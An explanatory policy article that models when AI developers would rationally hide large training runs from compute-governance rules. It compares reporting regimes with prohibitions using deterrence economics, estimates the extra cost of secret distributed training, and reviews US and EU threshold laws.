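# When evading AI compute rules is rational: reporting requirements and prohibitions compared

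## How a developer weighs complying against hiding a training run

Compute governance regulates artificial intelligence through the computing power needed to build it. Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, and since 2023 governments have adopted or proposed rules that apply once a developer uses more than a stated amount of computing power. Some rules only require the developer to tell an authority about the training run. Others require it to wait for permission or prohibit the run altogether. A developer can try to break any of these rules in secret, but hidden training is slower and costs more than open training, and the authority may find out. Whether a developer would still gain by hiding depends largely on which kind of rule it faces.

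### Thresholds and the rules attached to them

"Compute" can mean hardware or the amount of calculation it performs. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the amount of calculation to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's performance, in operations per second, then corresponds to the car's speed. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one basic arithmetic operation on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. A group of chips that sustains 10^19 operations a second would need about 116 days to perform 10^26 of them, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked.

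A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a rule applies, either to a single training run or to a cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster as any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are in different places. Writers often give cluster size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip) with the same capacity. A cluster threshold measures the capacity to do work rather than the work done in a run, so an authority can apply it before anyone starts training.

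Regulators favour compute as a measure for practical reasons. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate it before training and an authority can verify it afterwards. A compute threshold also leaves out universities and small firms, because only very large runs exceed it. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that compute is a rough proxy for danger and that better algorithms may reduce the amount a capable model needs, so they would use a threshold as a filter for further scrutiny. Sastry and colleagues call compute "detectable" because large training runs often need thousands of chips in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power.

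A threshold only fixes where a rule begins. What happens above it can take four forms:

- A reporting regime lets a run go ahead if the developer discloses it and meets the duties that follow, such as testing the model for dangerous capabilities.
- A licensing regime lets a run start only with an authority's permission.
- A cap forbids every run above some amount of training compute and leaves smaller runs alone.
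- A moratorium forbids runs for a period, after which developers may train again.

Caps, moratoria and permanent bans are all prohibitions, and all have had serious advocates. Pistillo and colleagues list proposals for registration, licensing and a pause in frontier development. Sastry and colleagues include required reporting and compute caps among their illustrative policies, though they disagree among themselves about which are desirable. They also name incentives for evasion among the main threats to compute governance.

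Evasion means breaking a rule and hiding the breach, while avoidance means lawfully staying outside the rule, for instance by training a model just below the threshold. Tax lawyers make the same distinction, but economists who study crime use "avoidance" for the money an offender spends on not getting caught. This section uses "concealment" for that spending instead.

### The economics of deterrence

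The idea that offenders weigh costs and benefits goes back to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. Its modern form comes from the Chicago economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, did without any special theory of the criminal mind: a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility of putting the same time and resources to another use. (Utility is the economist's measure of how much someone values an outcome.) If Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms, p the probability of conviction and U the offender's utility function, the expected utility of the offence is

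p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

A rise in p or f lowers this sum and so reduces offences. Prison terms also count towards f, because Becker measures them as lost earnings plus the value the prisoner puts on lost freedom. Offences also fall when lawful income rises, because the offender then has more to gain by staying honest. This effect gets less attention than fines and policing, but it accounts for most of the difference between a reporting rule and a ban.

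Becker argued that catching offenders uses up police and court time, while a fine only transfers money. If offenders care only about their average gain, the cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few of them and fine those few heavily. One later qualification matters a great deal for hidden training runs. In Becker's model, offenders do nothing to affect p, their chance of getting caught. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, let offenders pay to lower p and found that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best one.

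Heavier punishment discourages some people from offending, but it gives everyone who still offends a stronger reason to hide it. The legal scholar Chris Sanchirico illustrates this with a fine of 100,000 dollars. Cutting the chance of detection by one percentage point is then worth 1,000 dollars to the offender, and if the fine doubles, the same cut is worth 2,000 dollars. Sanchirico argues in *Detection Avoidance* (2006) that punishing the cover-up does not solve the problem, because offenders then have reason to cover up the cover-up, and so on without end. He would rather have investigators gather evidence in ways that make each dollar spent on concealment less effective. Langlais extended Malik's model and found cases in which tougher policy leads to fewer arrests while the number of crimes may go up, so a falling arrest count need not mean that a rule is working.

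Economically, a hidden training run is most similar to an illegal factory. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) models drug suppliers whose costs are higher than lawful producers' would be because they use less efficient methods that are harder to monitor, cannot enforce contracts in court, and lose their goods and face punishment if caught. Such a supplier breaks even when the price equals the sum of production cost, concealment cost and expected punishment, divided by the probability of escaping detection.

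"The Market for Illegal Goods: The Case of Drugs" compares banning a good with keeping it legal, taxing it, and pursuing only producers who go underground to escape the tax. It finds that a tax could cut output more than the best enforcement of a ban the state could afford, even with some producers underground. That result depends largely on how drug users respond to price, and a handful of AI companies is very different from a competitive drug market. But the individual producer's incentives also apply to AI developers. Evading a ban gains a producer a whole line of business, while evading a tax saves only the tax.

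### The decision rule

A developer's choice depends on eight quantities. The right-hand column gives a value for each, in millions of dollars except for s and p. The values are made up to illustrate the arithmetic and do not estimate any real run.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Open value: what the model is worth if the developer can use and sell it openly | 400 |
| H | Hidden value: what the model is worth if its training must stay secret | 400 |
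| K | Cost of an open run | 100 |
| s | Stealth penalty: the factor by which a hidden run costs more than an open run that yields an equally good model | 3 |
| p | Chance that the authority catches the developer | 0.2 |
| F | Fine, or the money value of any other punishment | 15 |
| r | Cost of reporting, with the duties that follow | 2 |
| A | Profit from the permitted alternative, the most profitable lawful thing to do in place of the forbidden run | 50 |

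A developer who hides the run pays sK whatever happens. With probability 1 − p the secret holds and the developer keeps a model worth H. With probability p the authority finds out, and the developer loses the model and pays F. Evading therefore pays

(1 − p)H − sK − pF.

Complying with a reporting regime pays V − K − r. Complying with a prohibition pays A.

In Becker's formula, a convicted offender keeps the income from the offence and pays the punishment out of it, but under this rule a developer who loses the model suffers a total punishment of H + F. This follows the drug model of Becker and colleagues, in which the police confiscate the goods. Hiding yields any profit only if H exceeds (sK + pF) / (1 − p), which corresponds to the break-even price in their model. With the example values, this threshold is 378.75 million dollars for a model that a developer who didn't hide the run could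 train for 100 million.

Licensing falls between reporting and prohibition, at a point that depends on the authority's habits. Let q be the chance of approval, d the share of the open value that survives the wait, and L the cost of applying. A developer who spends K only after approval, and who falls back on the permitted alternative after a refusal, can expect

q(dV − K) + (1 − q)A − L.

If approval is certain and immediate, this equals the payoff from reporting, with L in place of r. If refusal is certain, the developer gets its payoff under a ban, minus the cost of applying.

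### A worked example

The formulas give the following payoffs, in millions of dollars, for the example values and for the same values with V and H both raised from 400 to 450.

| Course of action | Payoff | V = H = 400 | V = H = 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the run | (1 − p)H − sK − pF | 17 | 57 |
| Report the run | V − K − r | 298 | 348 |
| Obey a prohibition | A | 50 | 50 |

At 400, the hidden run makes a small profit, but a developer would still do better to comply with either rule. At 450, hiding the run leaves the developer 7 million dollars better off than obeying the ban, but 291 million worse off than reporting.

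How expensive would reporting have to be before a developer preferred to hide? Rearranging the formulas gives the condition

r > (V − H) + (s − 1)K + p(H + F).

The right-hand side is the sum of the value that secrecy destroys, the extra cost of a stealthy run and the expected loss from detection. At V = H = 450 these are 0, 200 and 93 million dollars, so hiding the run is rational only if reporting costs more than 293 million dollars, nearly three times the price of the open run. A filing costs far less than that. The duties that come with reporting also belong in r and might cost far more than the filing itself, but they would have to be very burdensome to reach that level.

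The same condition implies that a more valuable model makes hiding less attractive under a reporting regime, because the developer has more to lose on discovery and could have trained the model openly anyway. Under a prohibition, the developer hides if H exceeds (A + sK + pF) / (1 − p), which is 441.25 million dollars in the example, so more developers hide as large models become more valuable.

Setting H equal to V also makes evasion look more profitable than it is. A company that makes its money selling access to models can hardly sell access to one it must hide, though it may still use that model in its own research. If secrecy halved the value of the 450-million-dollar model, hiding it would lose 123 million dollars, and no developer would evade even the ban.

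The authority could make obeying the ban more profitable for the developer with the 450-million-dollar model in three ways. It could raise the fine above 50 million dollars, more than three times its present level. It could raise the probability of detection, p, from 20 per cent to just over 21.5 per cent. This small increase is enough because it raises the developer's risk of losing the model as well as its risk of paying the fine. Or the authority could leave the developer a better lawful option, so that A exceeds 57 million dollars.

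Raising the fine also gives a developer more reason to spend on concealment, as Malik described. Suppose spending another 25 million dollars on concealment would cut the chance of detection from 20 to 15 per cent. With a fine of 15 million, that reduction is worth 5 per cent of the 465 million the developer would lose if caught, or 23.25 million, so the developer does not pay for it. With a fine of 100 million, the reduction is worth 27.5 million, so the developer does. The higher fine would still keep this developer from hiding, but by a smaller margin than the fine alone suggests, and any developer with a model valuable enough to hide regardless would be harder to catch.

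For a moratorium, A includes the chance to train the same model later. If the model would still be worth half of its 450 million when the moratorium ends, waiting pays 225 − 100 = 125 million, far more than hiding. A moratorium that people expect to be short should therefore be easier to enforce than a permanent ban, but one that keeps getting extended would lose this advantage. A generous cap has a similar effect because it lets the developer lawfully train a model that is nearly as good.

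On these numbers, licensing is closer to reporting than one might expect. If the wait reduces the open value by a fifth (d = 0.8) and the application costs 10 million, applying beats hiding the 450-million model once the chance of approval passes about 8 per cent. After a refusal, the developer faces the same choice as under a ban, where hiding pays 57 million and complying pays 50 million. But a refused applicant has already told the authority what it wants to build, and even slightly closer attention would push p past 21.5 per cent, above which hiding no longer pays more than complying.

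### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formulas compare average gains and losses, which assumes the developer is indifferent to risk. Hiding the 450-million model carries an 80% chance of gaining 150 million dollars and a 20% chance of losing 315 million. A cautious company would take the certain 50 million from the permitted alternative, even though hiding the model yields 7 million more on average. A start-up close to bankruptcy might hide a model even when doing so yields less on average, since its owners cannot lose more than the company has.

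Damage to a company's reputation acts like an addition to F, though no court sets it. Customers may leave after the authority exposes the company, and governments may stop awarding it contracts. In the example, the developer would obey the ban if discovery would cause it to lose more than 35 million dollars in goodwill. This deterrent is weaker for a little-known company, which has less goodwill to lose.

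The rule treats p as one number that the developer knows. Drivers have some sense of how often police stop speeders, but a developer considering a secret run has no such experience. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Sophisticated and Naive Offenders* describes a model in which some offenders know the true level of enforcement and others rely on their impressions until the authority reveals it. In that model, the authority does best by either enforcing strongly and publicising it or enforcing weakly and keeping quiet. Publicity would favour compliance with compute rules only if there were real detection capacity to publicise. Where the same penalty covers many kinds of breach, p also depends on which kind the developer chooses. Raskolnikov argues in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* that many taxpayers pick whichever strategies the government finds hardest to spot.

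The most important omission may be that staff can talk. A company needs employees to train a large model, and any of them can go to the authorities. Sanchirico points out that conspirators have reason to secretly keep copies of incriminating documents to bargain with if prosecutors come. If 100 people know about a run and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 39 per cent. At that p, the hidden 450-million model would lose about 33 million dollars instead of earning 57 million. Real employees do not decide independently, and loyalty or fear may keep a whole team silent, but p still grows with the number of people who know.

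Many people also obey the law without calculating whether breaking it would benefit them. Becker allowed for this with a catch-all variable that includes a person's willingness to commit an illegal act, and mentioned that education might make people more law-abiding. Reluctance to break the law can be treated as a further cost of hiding. Under the ban, a reluctance worth more than 7 million dollars would lead the developer of the 450-million model to comply. Under the reporting regime, even a wholly unscrupulous developer would report.

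States fit the formula least well. A government may want a model for its army or intelligence services, where secrecy doesn't reduce the model's value and may add to it, so H can equal or exceed V. Becker's theory can accommodate this because it is based on utility, with money only as a convenient measure. F, p and A are harder to fit. No court can fine a state as it would a company, so F becomes whatever sanctions or retaliation other states are willing to impose, and a government that controls access to its own territory can keep p low. A depends on what rivals do. A state that obeys a prohibition loses little ground if its rivals also obey. If it believes a rival is training in secret, it stands to lose far more by obeying, and hiding a run of its own can become the better choice even though its costs and chance of detection have not changed.

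## What it costs to train a large model across scattered sites

The worked example assumed a stealth penalty of 3, and whether hiding a run was worthwhile under a ban depended heavily on that number. With the other values unchanged, the developer of the 450-million-dollar model gains by hiding it only if the penalty is below about 3.07. The most detailed published estimate implies a penalty of roughly 1.3 for a run of 10^24 operations and 4.3 for a run of 10^25. In the example, a penalty of 1.3 would raise the hidden run's profit from 57 million dollars to 227 million, more than four times what the developer would earn by obeying the ban. A penalty of 4.3 would turn the profit into a loss of 73 million.

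A large data centre is hard to hide, so a developer who wants to keep a big training run secret has to spread it over smaller sites. Training is less efficient when it is split across distant sites.

### Why training usually happens in one cluster

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change every parameter so that the model would predict that text better, and apply the changes. The list of changes is called the gradient. A large run repeats this step hundreds of thousands of times. Thousands of chips share each batch, and all of them need the combined gradient before they can start the next one. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so chips holding different parts of the model also exchange intermediate results within every step.

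Ordinary training needs a very fast network, identical chips, and a stable pool of machines under one owner, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*. Stability matters because one failed chip holds up all the others. Meta used about 16,000 chips to train its largest Llama 3 model and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Network speed matters even more. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI considers using the standard method over home internet connections to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. It estimates that a single exchange of gradients would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

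### Training with little communication

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each site holds its own copy of the model and trains it alone, on its own share of the data, for a fixed number of steps H. The sites then compare how far each copy has moved from the common starting point. With M sites, the average movement is

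Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m),

where θ_start is the set of parameters that every site began the round with and θ_m is the copy at site m when the round ends. A second update rule turns Δ into a new common model, and all the sites start again from there. They exchange data once every H steps instead of at every step, so the traffic falls by a factor of H. Epoch AI reports that the inventors went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance.

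Later versions cut the traffic further. A site can send only the largest changes, in very low precision, and carry the remainder over to its next message so that little information is lost. It can also keep computing during the exchange.

The saving requires extra compute, because copies that train alone drift apart. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares training to walking downhill: two copies may descend parallel valleys, and their average can land on the hill between them. The extra compute needed grows with the number of copies and shrinks as models get larger. Epoch AI estimates that eight copies need 1.5 times the compute of a single cluster. If every further eightfold increase multiplied the compute by 1.5 again, 10,000 copies would need about six times as much as a single cluster, though Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation.

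### What open projects have achieved

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed runs, which span several clusters, from decentralised runs, which use hardware contributed by a community. Policy debates often confuse the two. A secret run by one company would be distributed, but it might have to use the slow connections that decentralised projects rely on. Both kinds of project are therefore informative, and all of those below were public.

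The company Covenant AI organised the largest decentralised run so far, Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). At least 70 participants, who could join and leave as they liked, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) over ordinary internet links. Rahman puts the training compute at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Compression shrank each message more than 146-fold, so participants needed only about 70 seconds to exchange results after every 20 minutes of computing. The chips spent about 94.5 per cent of the time computing, compared with 82 per cent in INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a model one seventh the size.

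Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained in an ordinary data centre on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 against Llama's 84.3. The method therefore works at this scale, but these comparisons are a poor measure of how much performance is lost by training across scattered sites. Lidin and colleagues concede that the models differ in data and training recipe. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and improvements in training data since then could hide a substantial loss.

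Google DeepMind has tested the approach under easier conditions. In April 2026 it published Decoupled DiLoCo, in which groups of chips don't wait for one another, so a breakdown in one place leaves the rest working. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation over similar distances. The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), reports matching ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters, using eight groups of chips.

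The researchers also simulated breakdowns in a system of 1.2 million chips. The decoupled system spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, against 58 per cent for an ordinary system that could shrink when chips failed and grow again afterwards. A single cluster of that size also wastes a lot of compute, so scattering the work could even save money. But these results are a best case for a developer who has to hide, because the company linked its own data centres over connections far faster than household broadband and used only eight groups, few enough that drift hardly matters.

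In a harder test, Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards whose owners came and went. The system processed 63 per cent as much text per unit of computing capacity as a centralised baseline, which implies that it needed about 1.6 times as much capacity to process the same amount of text. That figure comes from a real run, but it reflects unreliable volunteers as well as distance. It also leaves out any loss in model quality, though the model finished within a small margin of a centrally trained reference.

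Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or 20-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest runs overall has recently grown about fivefold a year. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest conventional ones. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

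Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralised training runs to reach the frontier this decade, mainly because of the supply of chips. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, had enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The machines that secure Bitcoin are worth about 30 billion dollars, and the same amount spent on AI would allow a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these two cases, Epoch AI infers that decentralised networks could grow to 30 to 3,000 times their current size. Its forecast covers projects that must persuade strangers to lend hardware, whereas a company or state that buys its own chips is limited by its budget.

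Spreading a training run across distant sites adds little cost or time if a developer can build in the open. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a run across 23 large sites along 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre-optic cable. The cable and its equipment would cost about 410 million dollars, adding less than 1 per cent to the price of the data centres, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. Companies still prefer single campuses because links can fail and getting permits for many sites takes work. Most of the penalty for training in secret therefore comes from having to avoid large sites and private cables.

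### Rahman's estimates

A May 2026 paper by Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, considers a well-funded developer whose sites are linked only by ordinary internet connections and must each stay below the strictest limit yet proposed for unregistered hardware. It uses a computer model calibrated on published experiments to find the cheapest hardware that reaches a given amount of training compute. The totals are about $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26.

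Two losses make the cost rise much faster than the compute. Increasing compute from 10^24 to 10^25 multiplies the cost by 19, and increasing it from 10^25 to 10^26 multiplies the cost by 124.

Rahman writes the first as η, the share of the operations performed that a single cluster would have needed for the same training. It covers drift between copies, usually the largest part, and smaller losses from infrequent exchanges and compression. The second, χ, concerns the balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Each compute budget has a best balance, known as the Chinchilla balance after a DeepMind model. Small sites have little memory, which pushes a developer to choose a model that is too small for the budget and train it for too long. An open run could produce an equally good model with less compute.

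A hidden run incurs both losses at once, so the stealth penalty is 1 / (η × χ). Rahman reports η and χ separately, and the penalties here are calculated from them.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware | η | χ | Stealth penalty | Open run that yields an equally good model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | $30.7 million | 0.37 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
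| 10^26 | $3.80 billion | 0.39 | 0.21 | 12 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

(The cheapest hardware for 10^24 overshoots its target, which is why the open equivalent is larger than 10^24.)

Rahman also writes that scattered training at 10^25 costs "about 3×" as much as centralised training. This is close to 1/η (1 / 0.37 = 2.7), but it understates what the developer gives up because it leaves out the loss in model quality. The stealth penalty, which includes that loss, is 4.3.

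The last column of the table also qualifies the paper's conclusion that scattered training can produce models as capable as the current frontier. After the adjustment for quality, 3.8 billion dollars of hidden hardware is equivalent to an open run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023. Better algorithms would make a new model stronger than GPT-4 at the same compute, but by 2025 the largest open runs had used more than 20 times as much.

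Dividing each hardware total by its penalty gives a rough price for the equipment that an equally good open run would need over the same period. That price is about $1.2 million at 10^24, $7 million at 10^25 and $320 million at 10^26. Secrecy adds about $0.4 million at 10^24, $24 million at 10^25 and $3.5 billion at 10^26. These added costs equal (s − 1)K in the decision rule if an operation costs the same in open and hidden runs. The penalty strongly deters very large hidden runs but only weakly deters those at 10^24, the threshold the strictest proposal would set.

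### How far to trust the numbers

The estimate at 10^24 is fairly reliable because Covenant-72B used about half that much compute. The estimate at 10^25 assumes about 20 times as much compute as any real run of this kind has used, and the one at 10^26 assumes more than 200 times as much. Rahman fitted the main loss factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated them to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Under pessimistic assumptions about a single factor, the quality-adjusted compute of one very large scenario falls by 49 per cent, which would nearly double its penalty. Rahman considers the finding that scattered runs can cross the thresholds to be robust, but the exact values above 10^26 to be very uncertain.

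Some assumptions favour the evader. One is that there will be enough good text. A run at 10^26 would need tens of trillions of distinct tokens, more than anyone has yet gathered from the open web, and repeating text would lower the model's quality. Another is that the sites finish their work at the same moment. A third is that the developer can take two years, which is sensible only under a ban that slows everyone else down. At the current speed of progress, Rahman's own formula limits a worthwhile run to about four and a half months. Reaching 10^25 in that time would take more than five times the hardware, raising the cost from 31 million dollars to at least 165 million, and drift between the additional copies would also increase the penalty.

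The totals cover only equipment. They leave out electricity, premises, wages and the cost of avoiding detection, which an evader must also pay. But chips keep some resale value after the run, so the net cost of the hardware is lower than its purchase price.

The estimated quality loss may also be too high. Rahman notes that developers often train a model for longer than the Chinchilla balance recommends, because a smaller model takes less compute to run and many models use about as much compute in service as in training. The adjustment treats all of that extra training as waste. At 10^25, where the model gets about seven times the recommended amount of training, the true penalty could plausibly be closer to 2.7 than to 4.3. At 10^26 it gets about 51 times the recommended amount, which no developer would choose, so most of the loss is probably real. The argument is also weaker for a secret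 model, since a company that can't sell access will probably run the model less.

Technical progress helps evaders. Rahman originally assumed 16-fold compression but raised the figure to 150-fold after Covenant-72B came out. *SPICE* (2026) describes a method in which each copy exchanges a small part of its parameters with a larger number of partners, and reports that quality falls less as the number of copies grows. Drift is the largest part of η in most of the runs Rahman models, so a method like this would reduce the penalty if it worked at scale. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that their system compares better with ordinary training as models grow. A law based on today's penalty would need regular review.

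### Who would pay

Rahman calls the extra cost "economically unpalatable" today but thinks developers might accept it if rules became a bottleneck. The decision rule supports both judgements. At the scale of 10^26, the extra hardware costs 3.5 billion dollars, far more than complying with a reporting duty would, but a company or state that values a forbidden model highly enough might pay that much under a ban.

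In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, a 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call fears about decentralized training overstated. They argue that only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier run, even one spread over several locations. A government could watch the chip purchases of so few firms, and cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of compute. They add that scattered sites would need huge fibre-optic cables, whose construction would be easy to notice.

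Covenant-72B has since weakened the point about cables, though only for a model far below the frontier. The point about ownership holds up better. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, a study for the think tank RAND, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) find that distributed training would let Europe combine chips now in clusters too small for frontier work, but would not add any. At the start of 2026, Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation and the United States about 1.4 million. The stealth penalty makes the shortage worse for an evader, who needs several times as many chips as an open competitor for the same result.

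How reassuring this is depends on the threshold. Few organisations can spend 3.8 billion dollars on chips, and authorities could keep a list of them. Thousands of companies and nearly every government could afford 31 million, let alone 1.6 million, so watching a dozen technology giants would miss most possible evaders at those thresholds. To catch them, authorities would have to track much smaller quantities of chips, which is one of the countermeasures proposed alongside the treaty on training runs above 10^24 operations.

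Heim and Pilz's argument concerns pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text. Rahman's estimates cover only that phase because it is the hardest to spread across sites. Developers now put a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from automatic scores. Much of that work consists of generating attempts, which separate machines can do with little communication. Transformer warns that this shift could make training harder to monitor, although Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told the publication that researchers understand the new methods less well. If reinforcement learning is as easy to spread across sites as it seems, the penalty for a whole model would be lower than the figures in the table.

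## Laws that require reporting: the United States and the European Union

The main American and European laws with compute thresholds let developers train models of any size. They require developers to disclose information about their largest models and, in some cases, to test them and follow a published safety plan. A developer who hides a run avoids the cost of these duties but incurs the stealth penalty, which by Rahman's figures is about 4.3 for a run of 10^25 operations and 12 for one of 10^26.

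### What the laws require

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained what Pistillo and colleagues call the first living example of a compute threshold. The order covered training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing models the order covered. That September it proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

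Every quarter, a company would have had to notify BIS of any run or cluster above the thresholds that it planned for the next six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions about the security of the training process, the ownership of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests. The rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which makes wilfully withholding such information a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the rule never took effect. The rule's 2024 entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it only as a proposal.

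California kept the 10^26 threshold in SB 53, enacted in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the law's duties fall on developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year. These developers must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All covered developers must publish basic information when they release a model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Because the duties apply to the finished model and the developer's conduct, a company can begin a training run above 10^26 without telling anyone and still comply.

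New York and Illinois have followed California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out that law, lists both states' frameworks as inspired by it. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Illinois law is SB 315.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue in the notification that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate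 them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 and the proposed Commerce rule | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for biological models; clusters of 10^20 operations a second | Quarterly notices and answers to questions | $10,000 and a year in prison, under the Defense Production Act | Revoked in January 2025; rule never final |
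| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Safety plan, transparency reports, incident reports | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | Safety plan, incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

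### Hiding costs far more than complying

BIS estimated that its survey would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year, and that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If 15 companies split the work equally and paid $200 an hour, each would spend about $67,000 a year, or about 0.1 per cent of the cost of a training run at the threshold.

Complying with the duties that follow a report costs more than filing it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU Act could cost up to 400,000 euros for some systems and models, or add up to 17 per cent to development costs. These estimates cover AI projects in general. A percentage that fits a small company's product probably overstates the burden on a very large training run, because the cost of writing documents and running tests does not rise in proportion to compute.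 The 17 per cent figure is therefore a cautious estimate of compliance costs to compare with the cost of hiding.

Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* cites a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that an open run costs 7 to 10 million dollars at 10^25 operations and 70 to 100 million at 10^26. The extra cost of hiding a run is (s − 1)K in the decision rule.

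| Threshold | Cost of an open run (K) | Stealth penalty (s) | Extra cost of hiding, (s − 1)K | Compliance at 17 per cent of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU) | $7–10 million | 4.3 | $23–33 million | $1.2–1.7 million |
| 10^26 (California, New York) | $70–100 million | 12 | $770 million–1.1 billion | $12–17 million |

Hiding adds about 19 times as much to the cost as complying does at the EU threshold, and about 65 times as much at the American one. Clark's prices are old and chips have become cheaper, but the ratios would stay the same because both costs are multiples of K. If the penalty at 10^25 is only 2.7, the lower figure that Rahman's work could support, hiding still adds ten times as much as complying. The extra cost at 10^26 is much larger, about 3.5 billion dollars, when calculated from Rahman's hardware totals, because they include buying all the equipment.

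A developer who hid a training run at the American threshold could train an equally good model in the open with only 2.1 × 10^25 operations. That is well below the threshold in California and New York, so the open run would be lawful without any reporting and would cost about a twelfth as much.

The EU threshold is low enough that this escape mostly disappears, so the other terms of the decision rule matter more. For example, a run might cost 10 million dollars in the open and produce a model worth 60 million if the company can sell it and 30 million if it must stay secret. If the company reports the run, compliance adds 17 per cent to the cost, leaving a profit of 48.3 million. Doing the run in secret costs 43 million in total, so the company loses 13 million even if nobody ever looks for the run. With a 20 per cent chance of detection and a fine of 15 million, the expected loss grows to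 22 million. If secrecy did not reduce the model's value and nobody looked, hiding would earn 17 million, still far less than reporting.

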